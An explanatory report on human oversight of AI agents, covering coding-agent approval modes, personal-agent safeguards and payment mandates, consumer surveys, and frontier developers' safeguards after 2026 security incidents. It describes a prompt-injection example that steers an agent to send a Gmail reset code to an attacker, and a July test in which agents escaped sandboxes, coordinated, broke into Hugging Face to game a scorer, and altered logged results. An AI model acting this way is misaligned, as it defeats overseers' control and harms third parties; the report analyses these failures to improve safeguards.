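Version control stores earlier versions of a project, so a developer can see what an agent changed in a file and reverse it. Partly for this reason, Anthropic lets auto mode edit project files without review. Version control does not protect databases or emails, and it can fail to protect recent work that the developer has not yet saved as a version. Auto mode now checks for such work before it allows a command that might discard it.

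When the agent finishes, it can submit its changes as a pull request, a proposal that other developers can read before adding the code to the shared project. At Adobe, agents in auto mode build and check pages for the company's website, and engineers review the finished pull requests rather than each command.

Code reviewers may struggle to keep up with the extra code that agents produce. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although the customers who chose to use it may already have been more productive. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each will have about 25% more to review, and code review could become as superficial as command approval.

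Companies are also automating part of this check. OpenAI uses a model to review every internal pull request. The company found that avoiding false alarms matters more for usability than catching every fault, because developers ignore a tool that often interrupts them needlessly. If the same family of models writes the code, approves the commands and reviews the result, a shared flaw could affect all three steps. A person who understands the code may then be the most independent check left.

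### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. The researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. They could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could see only separate actions from the other companies' agents, of which they sampled 998,481.

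| Measure in Claude Code | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which all actions run without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the period between the agent starting work and stopping. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

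Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they have little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but people don't always interrupt as a safety check. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes people missed.

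The most experienced users may also have wanted more automation from the start. The data on automatic approval cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that these users may take on harder tasks, which would require more interruptions anyway.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions can prevent mistakes the user would not have foreseen, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not ask at the right moments.

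For agents that other companies had built, 80% of actions appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share involving a person fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, perhaps because nobody can approve hundreds of steps. People were therefore less involved where mistakes might be harder to spot.

Claude produced these estimates by classifying the actions, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them. In checks on internal data, it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. It could also have missed safeguards outside the data, such as a manager who reviews the agent's work later.

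Anthropic's study of its own users draws on records that outsiders cannot obtain, so outsiders cannot check the results. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that laws should not require people to approve every action, since such laws would make its product slower to use. The evidence on prompts supports that conclusion fairly well, but gives less support to the idea that experienced users notice the problems that matter. Testing that idea would require data on the harm they missed.

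### What developers say they would allow

Developers say they want more control than these figures might suggest. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at Microsoft about where they did and did not want AI in their work over the next one to three years. They invited 8,000 people, received 1,193 replies and analysed the 448 that remained after removing incomplete, careless and uninformative ones. These developers gave 1,535 answers about particular tasks. Three language models sorted the answers by the most autonomy each would allow AI, and two researchers checked a sample and largely agreed.

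In 74% of answers, developers would at most let the AI do work that they approved before it took effect. In many of these, they would accept only suggestions, or no AI at all. In another 10%, they would let the AI go ahead unless someone stopped it, and in 16%, they would let it work with almost no human involvement.

| Type of work | Typical limit | Odds of accepting more autonomy, compared with development |
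|---|---|---|
| Testing, code review and security | AI acts, developer approves | 1.67 |
| Development | AI acts, developer approves | 1 |
| Infrastructure and operations | AI acts, developer approves | 0.79 (not significant) |
| Design and planning | AI suggests | 0.42 |
| Mentoring, communication, learning and documentation | AI suggests | 0.33 |

Developers were most willing to delegate checking, often because they saw the AI as an extra safeguard, though many still wanted to approve the result of a code review themselves. Delegating checking could backfire if AI also writes most of the code, because the AI would then replace a more independent human check.

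Developers' reasons for keeping control went beyond safety. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work, and those who identified with a task were less likely to give up the final decision. Developers with demanding tasks were more willing to let AI decide. Those with more AI experience also accepted more autonomy, as did those with a greater tolerance for risk, but years of experience in software made no clear difference. The forecasting experiments found that people like to keep some control over an algorithm, and for developers part of the motive seems to be pride in their work.

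The 74% is an estimate for one company that strongly encourages AI, so developers elsewhere might be more cautious. Developers with firm views may have been more likely to write detailed answers, and the researchers counted answers between two levels as the lower one, which slightly raises the figure.

The survey and the usage data are less contradictory than they look. A developer can let an agent run 200 commands without asking and still read the finished code before anyone uses it. That would count as keeping the decision in the survey, but as full automatic approval in Claude Code's records. Many developers seem to reject approving every step but still want to approve the outcome.

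### Fewer safeguards or different ones

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Large organisations were to get notice before their default changed. Many people never change a default, so high use of auto mode after the switch is weaker evidence of acceptance. The earlier figures are more informative because users had to choose to switch checks off, and a quarter of sessions began that way.

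Whether the change removes a safeguard depends on what a person did before. People who had switched off all checks gain one, and those who approved prompts without reading them closely probably benefit too, if the study with paid testers is a fair guide. Developers who read every command carefully may be less protected, and Anthropic wrote in its earlier account that for them auto mode is "arguably a regression". Its later claim that auto mode matches or beats manual review doesn't contradict this, because it concerns typical users.

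Some employers have adopted auto mode to restore safeguards that their staff had abandoned. Gusto, a payroll company, introduced it because constant permission prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. Auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Some of those blocks were surely false alarms, but if engineers had bypassed all checks, nothing would have been blocked.

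Overall, people are therefore approving fewer steps, and software is enforcing more limits. Some of these limits are firmer than others. A sandbox or a separate database blocks an action even if nobody recognises the danger, while a reviewing model has to recognise it. Codex runs in a sandbox by default, and users can turn on Auto-review for requests to leave it. Claude Code's auto mode can run without a sandbox, in which case users depend more on the reviewing model. Anthropic has added some firmer rules, including a category of data leaks that the reviewing model should never approve, though a model still has to identify them.

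For high-stakes changes to live systems, such as the database that Lemkin lost, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

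## Personal agents: approvals and spending limits against open access

A personal agent reads its owner's email, books travel and buys goods. Some of its mistakes, such as an email to the wrong person, are harder to undo than a coding agent's changes to a file. Some companies therefore make the agent ask before sensitive actions, limit which accounts it can access and cap what it can spend. Other developers give it broad, ongoing access so it can act at any hour without asking. In surveys from 2026, most people wanted limits, but OpenClaw, an agent with few limits by default, spread quickly early that year.

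### Where ChatGPT stops and asks

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It could browse websites, fill in forms and use connected accounts such as Gmail. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* and AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* describe how much it could do alone.

| Action | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Consequential actions in general | Asked for permission first |
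| Checking out a shopping cart | Waited for the user's input |
| Sending an email | Worked only while the user supervised |
| Making a bank transfer | Refused |

Refusing bank transfers limits the agent's scope, while the other three safeguards depend on a person reading what the agent proposes. According to OpenAI, the agent in its Atlas browser also could not run code, download files or install extensions, and it paused on certain sensitive sites until the user was watching.

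Purchase confirmations cannot prevent every kind of harm. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that, while doing research, reads a malicious web comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to an attacker's website. The agent buys nothing, so a spending limit does not apply. Disconnecting Gmail would stop the attack. OpenAI advises users to enable only the apps needed for the current task and to take over the browser to enter passwords. This advice is sensible, but following it means adjusting the agent's access for every task, and many users will probably leave everything connected.

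ChatGPT Work has since replaced ChatGPT agent, according to Spur, a seller of customer-messaging software. ChatGPT Work launched on 9 July 2026 and asks the user before it makes bookings or payments.

Businesses can relax some of these checks. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, its agents for companies need human approval by default before they change anything in a connected app, but the agent's builder can change this rule. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes similar settings for reading from connected accounts and acting in them, and in some workspaces the options include "Never ask". Many users of coding agents turned off approval prompts or stopped reading them, and office workers may well do the same. The share of workspaces that choose "Never ask" would be better evidence of what people accept than polls.

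### One purchase under Google's payment protocol

An approval prompt is part of the product that runs the agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google created as an open-source project, instead places limits in the payment system, where an agent cannot change them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for online authentication, now hosts work on the standard. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

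The documentation includes sample records for a purchase of trainers while the shopper is away. The purchase works as follows:

1. The shopper tells the agent what to buy, and the agent drafts the terms. A screen that no language model controls shows the terms to the shopper, who confirms them with, for example, a fingerprint.
2. This creates two signed instructions, called mandates. One allows a single pair of limited-edition gold trainers, in women's size 9, from one named shop. The other allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop. Both expire after an hour.
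3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the trainers at $199.
4. The agent signs a final version of each mandate. It sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the shopper's card details, such as a digital wallet. That company's software compares the price and the shop with the shopper's limits, and releases a payment token only if they match.
5. The shop's software compares the basket with the shopper's original instruction. The shop's payment processor then checks that the token is valid for this checkout.
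6. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

If the agent had misread the price or a malicious web page had sent it to a different shop, the payment would have failed at step 4 or 5. The checks use ordinary code rather than a language model, so they are not prone to the same misunderstandings as the agent. They cannot catch the shopper's own mistakes, however. If a shopper who wears size 8 signs for size 9, all the checks will pass.

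The refund then depends on the shop. In the example, the signed checkout includes a 30-day return policy, so the shopper could return the trainers like any other customer. If the shop sent the wrong pair and refused to help, the shopper could dispute the payment, using the mandates and receipts to prove what was agreed. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover how disputes are handled, so it does not guarantee a refund. If the shopper signed for "any trainers under $200" and simply hates the ones that arrive, the same records give the shop good evidence that the shopper authorised the purchase.

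The $200 limit applies to each payment, so it has the same weakness as the invoice agent's £50 cap. A hijacked agent that used the mandate three times within the hour could spend $597. AP2 forbids agents from reusing a mandate in this way, but an attacker who controls the agent might get around that rule. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping payments, though the specification does not require them to. A shopper can add a total budget for repeat purchases.

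The purchase may also have fewer independent checks than it seems to, because AP2 lets one company play several or all of the roles. If the company that makes the agent also runs the wallet and processes the payment, one fault in its software could defeat several checks at once.

For each purchase, AP2 lets shoppers either limit the agent in advance or, if they want more control, see and approve the final basket. A shop that is unsure what the shopper wanted can also refuse to continue until the shopper returns and confirms the order.

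AP2 is better evidence of what companies are building than of what people use. Its sample programs work with imitation payment providers, and according to the documentation, the protocol will become critical "in the near future", when people delegate more of their purchases. Even if every shop adopted AP2, it would protect only payments and would not stop the reset code in OpenAI's example from reaching the attacker.

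### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, first released it in November 2025 under a different name. It became popular in late January 2026 and soon had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

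Stars are a poor measure of use. A star works like a bookmark, so people can give one to a project they never install. People can also install OpenClaw and abandon it the same afternoon. The star count reflects a great deal of interest, mostly from people who visit a site for developers.

By default, OpenClaw carries out its owner's instructions directly on the owner's computer, where it can use the same files and programs as the owner. It has a sandbox, but the owner must turn it on. The owner also chooses which email, calendar and other accounts to connect. Those connections stay open, so the agent can work on a schedule or respond to a new message while the owner is asleep. This makes it more useful than an agent that waits for approval, but a malicious email can also reach it when nobody is watching.

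Security problems appeared within weeks. Researchers found malicious add-ons in the agent's public directory and a flaw that could let an attacker take control of the agent after its owner clicked a single bad link. The developers fixed the flaw and began scanning add-ons for malware.

Scanning does not limit what an add-on can do after it passes, and it cannot catch an instruction hidden in an ordinary email. In OpenAI's example of the reset code, an OpenClaw owner with a connected mailbox would depend largely on the language model's judgement. Some owners run the agent on a spare computer, which protects the files on their main computer but not the accounts they connect to the agent.

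### What people say they would allow

Four surveys asked people about agents that act for them. Censuswide, a polling company, surveyed UK adults, and TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* reports the answers. The Paypers covers a survey by SEON, which sells fraud prevention. Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents* covers one by Ping Identity, which sells identity software. The consultancy EY published its own results in EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*

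| Survey | People asked | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censuswide | 2,000 UK adults | Control they would give an agent | 34% none; 27% it prepares things and waits for approval; 23% it does routine tasks alone but asks about important ones |
| SEON | 2,026 US adults, online, October 2026 | What would increase their trust | 50% human support when something goes wrong; 42% ability to reverse mistakes; 39% strong identity checks; 23% nothing |
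| Ping Identity | Consumers in several countries | Spending they would allow | 42% no more than $100; 22% no transactions |
| EY | More than 18,000 people in 23 markets | What they had used in the past six months | 16% AI that acts for them without human intervention; 10% agents that buy products |

TechRadar summarizes the Censuswide survey as showing that 84% of Britons fear handing too much control to agents. That figure combines the first three answers, including the 23% who would let an agent handle routine tasks without asking. If the remaining 16% were comfortable with more control rather than undecided, about two-thirds would let an agent do at least some work for them. The people who want an agent to wait for approval want something close to AP2's mode with the shopper present. Those who would allow routine tasks are closer to the other mode, in which the shopper sets limits in advance.

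The top two answers in SEON's survey are remedies that matter only after something has gone wrong, like the right to appeal that people valued in the permit experiment. AP2's receipts could support a refund claim, but they do not provide a person to call. OpenClaw provides neither a refund nor a customer service desk, because it is a free program that people run themselves. However, SEON's respondents could pick several answers, and the results do not show how much convenience they would give up for any of them.

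Approval prompts also rely on people's judgment, and in SEON's survey 43% lacked confidence in judging whether an agent's request was legitimate. Among baby boomers, 61% were hardly or not at all confident, compared with 28% of millennials. Older people were also the most cautious in the Censuswide survey, where 47% of those over 55 would give an agent no control. If they did use one, they might insist on approving its actions and still be unable to spot a bad request. A spending cap would protect them better, because they would only have to understand it once.

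### Why the figures differ

The surveys differ most on how many people use agents. SEON found that 68% of Americans use one at least weekly for a personal task, while EY found that only 16% of people worldwide had used AI that acts for them in the past six months. Differences between countries cannot easily explain the gap, since EY's figure was nearly a quarter even in the most enthusiastic markets. SEON's respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots as agents. If so, the 68% is a poor measure of how many people let software act without them.

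Answers within Ping Identity's survey differed widely depending on the question. Only 5% of people were comfortable with AI taking action with their approval, and 3% with routine transactions without final approval, yet 42% would let an agent spend up to $100. One possible explanation is that people had to choose a single level of involvement. The other two levels were low-stakes support (56%) and recommendations (29%), and the four figures add up to 93%. People who chose recommendations might still accept a small purchase when a later question included a spending cap.

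The 3% also looks low beside Ping Identity's figures for individual countries, which show that 70% of people in India and 60% in Indonesia were open to letting AI make decisions independently. Biometric Update gives no sample size for 2026, but Ping Identity's *With only 23% confident in spotting scams, consumers crave stronger security* (2025) reports that the previous survey covered 10,500 people in 11 countries, including 500 each in India and Indonesia. With the same mix in 2026, the Indians and Indonesians who were open to the idea would alone make up about 6% of everyone surveyed. The questions must therefore have meant different things to people. Being open to an idea is easier than being comfortable with it, and "decisions" need not involve money.

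Income differences also make a $100 limit hard to interpret across countries, since $100 is a much larger share of a typical income in Jakarta than in San Francisco. The published figures leave out the other 36% of respondents, some of whom may have been willing to let an agent spend far more.

Other surveys add to the spread:

- Visa commissioned a Harris Poll in May 2026, in which 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. When Visa secured the transaction, the figure rose to 61%.
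- YouGov surveyed 2,080 UK adults in June for the payments firm ACI Worldwide. In Digital Transactions' *A Survey Shows a Need to Bolster Trust in Agentic Commerce* (2026), 19% trusted agents to follow guidance on everyday purchases, and 55% trusted a human expert.
- Aevi (2026), a payments company, surveyed more than 3,000 US adults and found that 54% worried they would be unable to stop or override an AI's payment decisions.
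- PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* reports a much more favourable headline figure, but makes clear that people wanted controls, reversibility and familiar payment methods once money was involved.

Visa's result comes closest to testing a safeguard, but Visa sponsored the survey, and the question offered only Visa's own product as a remedy. The 38-point rise could therefore reflect a familiar brand as much as any particular protection. A question about another card company or a government guarantee might have produced a similar increase.

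The other sponsors have similar interests. SEON helps businesses detect fraud, and Ping Identity's *New solution brings enterprise visibility, runtime control and accountability to Claude* (2026) advertises software that can require human approval for an agent's actions or revoke its access. Both companies benefit if businesses believe that customers are nervous. EY advises companies on AI, so it benefits if they believe that customers are nervous but about to adopt agents anyway. These interests influence which questions people are asked and which results appear in the headline, though they do not make the answers false.

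EY argues that people distrust AI in the abstract and use it regardless. Its figures on use are self-reported, and much of that use is low-risk, such as planning a route. Someone can consistently ask a chatbot for a recipe every day and refuse to give it access to a bank account. In the UK, TechRadar's *Trust is not keeping pace with technological capability* reports that 74% had used AI in the past six months and 14% would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous AI.

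EY also claims that people's concerns are not slowing adoption, but its summary for Norway says that trust concerns are holding back wider use of autonomous AI. Another obstacle may be that most people don't need an agent that chooses and buys everything by itself. In EY's figures, 57% of people wanted faster service from AI and 57% wanted lower prices, but only 25% were motivated by having fewer decisions to make.

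### Does OpenClaw's popularity refute the polls?

OpenClaw's rapid growth is compatible with even the survey results that show the most caution. Ping Identity's lowest figure was the 3% who were comfortable with routine transactions without final approval. If the same share of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States felt this way, that would be about 8 million people. OpenClaw could have a million American users, far more than can be proved from its stars, and all of them could belong to that group. Its popularity would be evidence against the polls only if many more people gave it broad access, or if its users resembled the general public.

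Evidence suggests that early users of agents are unusual. National Law Review describes adoption as concentrated among wealthier, highly educated people in white-collar jobs. The Censuswide survey found a large difference by age, with 20% of people aged 25 to 34 comfortable giving an agent a high level of control. OpenClaw requires more technical skill than an app from a large company, which narrows the group further. People who can set it up may be better at limiting the damage, or more willing to take risks.

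EY's survey is a stronger challenge. It found that 11% of people let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks without intervention, more than three times the share in Ping Identity's survey who were comfortable with routine transactions without final approval. Some of that 11% may have been thinking of older services, such as an app that moves spare change into savings. If so, people already accept automation when the task is narrow and the sums are small, which supports limited designs over open ones.

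Early adopters can still change what others consider normal, and EY expects them to. Robotaxi passengers also reported better opinions after a ride. But EY's survey compares different people at a single point in time, and those who tried AI first may have already trusted it. The same may be true of the robotaxi riders.

Researchers could get a better answer by following new users for several months and recording which accounts they connect to an agent, what spending limit they set and whether they raise it after successful purchases. Researchers could also randomly assign the default limit, since many people never change the default. In a similar experiment with OpenClaw, they could turn the sandbox on for half of new installations and count how many owners turn it off.

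## Frontier AI developers after the 2026 security incidents

People who run a personal agent can limit it only from the outside, mainly by choosing which accounts it can reach and how much it may spend. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can also change the model itself and watch it work. They use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's safeguards failed during a test, and its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

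### The layers around a strong model

Developers usually describe these safeguards as layers:

- **Training** rewards a model for completing tasks and for staying within its instructions. It makes harmful actions less likely but cannot block them.
- **Input and output classifiers** are separate models that screen requests and answers, for example to refuse help with a cyberattack.
- **Isolated test environments** are sandboxes in which the developer trains and tests a model.
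- **Monitoring** software checks a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and alerts staff to anything suspicious.
- **Staged access** lets staff or selected testers use a model, or its most dangerous features, before other people can.

None of these safeguards is reliable alone. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

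OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staged access worked better. A model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. Only OpenAI staff were using it at the time, and the company paused their access.

### The July test

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. It relied on sandboxes to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

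The agents got past both kinds of isolation. They exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into OpenAI's research systems. Between 11 and 13 July they also broke into parts of Hugging Face, where they obtained login details, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was unaffected.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands in the tests, had used an improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part. Many of them had written in their reasoning that the attack was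 outside their task. A few refused to join.

Impossible tasks seem to have started the trouble. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI had not included that check, so they already had answers that would have passed.

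### Which layers failed together

| Layer | What happened in the July tests |
|---|---|
| Training | Earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing of OpenAI's systems |
| Classifiers | OpenAI had switched them off |
| Sandboxes | Agents found unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes shared |
| Monitoring of reasoning | It covered most internal coding and many training runs, but not these tests |
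| Security alerts | Staff investigated on 27 June and 5 July, but did not end the tests |
| Staged access | The research model was for internal use only, but its agents reached outside systems |

Some of these failures had a common cause. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI removed the classifiers, the usual safety instructions and the automated reviewer together. The separate sandboxes depended on the same supporting service. Many of the agents were copies of one model, so they had learned the same habits in training.

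Communication between the agents made matters worse. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of their sandbox. If they are isolated, one gets out on average. If the first to succeed can tell the others how, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 can get out, or about 632 on average. A sandbox that is strong enough for one agent can therefore be too weak for a group. By sharing what they found, the agents created a common cause of failure that a fixed β in the beta-factor model would not capture.

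The missing layers probably mattered a lot. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its ordinary product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into its infrastructure. In the invented example, a hundredfold reduction would cut the chance of any escape from 63% to 1%. OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary, and METR did not check them because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

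The security alerts failed for a different reason. Staff received them but did not grasp how serious the problem was. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the tests and decided to let them continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service. Staff repaired the service, and testing resumed two days later. Those leading the response did not understand how important the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

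Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so the monitor might be worse at spotting a new kind of attack. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had stopped the tests.

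Monitoring depends on accurate records too. METR found that agents had altered the recorded results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The trials were small, and the agents meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, although METR adds that the agents' steps to set up the deception remained visible.

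### What the developers paused and restricted

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while the company used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the models' behaviour.

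OpenAI now puts two separate barriers between high-risk agents and the rest of its network, so that a single flaw should not let them out. When it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also requires monitoring of the model's reasoning. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

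The 30-minute rule may be the most useful of these changes because staff now need a reason to continue the tests, whereas in June they needed one to stop. The rule still relies on people to respond, and OpenAI is working on systems that would shut down an evaluation if nobody did. But the alerts depend partly on readable reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

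OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It then shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. This is fairly strong evidence that safety concerns can delay a product, and it suggests that the changes after July had not solved the underlying problem.

Other developers had similar failures. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then entered outside organisations' systems. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testers had seen its models exceed the intended limits of a test. Some of these tests deliberately used weaker safeguards, so how the industry measures dangerous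 abilities may be a common cause of these failures.

Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments. Halting the evaluations reduced the chance of another escape but left fewer outside checks on what the models could do. Developers could avoid this trade-off if they had test environments they trusted with their strongest models.

These pauses were voluntary, and the companies decided when to end them. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Its later pauses show that it will sometimes stop without such a pledge, but outsiders now have a weaker commitment to hold it to, especially when competition is close.

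### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon made a similar promise. Developers already used outside testers, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how such testers could confirm the company's claims about a model. An embedded evaluator should be able to see more, including how the company trains the model and uses it internally.

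Anthropic chose Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developer they assess.

Anthropic has since given METR employee-level access as well. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, one security specialist welcomed this as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Another, Jacob Krell, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

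OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
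| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own safety tests | Six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This is less than Altman promised, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). For example, OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may interview. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though he considers the assessors credible and the work worthwhile.

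OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information before publication, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so they can at least see where the check was incomplete.

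Evaluators had to negotiate for such terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

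Employees may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to mention a problem that the documents leave out.

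If the company selects the records and the witnesses, an outside evaluator may miss the same problems as the company's own staff. METR's investigation of the July attack had a further weakness of this kind, because it relied partly on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Its three researchers had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents using that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged considering how its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, although it stood by its conclusions.

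Better access would not solve every problem, because test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators can still check how a company handles warnings, and the mishandling of warnings was one of the clearest failures before the Hugging Face breach.

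### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and keep them from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
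2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Only the controls in the first layer can stop a model directly. The other layers check whether those controls work, and all of them might rely on the same company records. If staff fail to recognise or record an incident, the auditor and the board may never hear about it.

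The Accord is voluntary and does not name a common auditor or a standard way to test models. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Laws requiring audits would give outsiders more power to insist on them.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists those deadlines.

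| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may at first have to judge each company by its own rules. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its work under the Accord, and Anthropic has also begun bringing in evaluators. The other commitments were still mostly plans in early December.

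### Whether the public noticed

The best available baseline is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked the same questions of about 1,300 US adults in two waves. The panel was recruited by probability sampling, and most people answered both times. But the second wave ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

| Answer | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
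|---|---|---|
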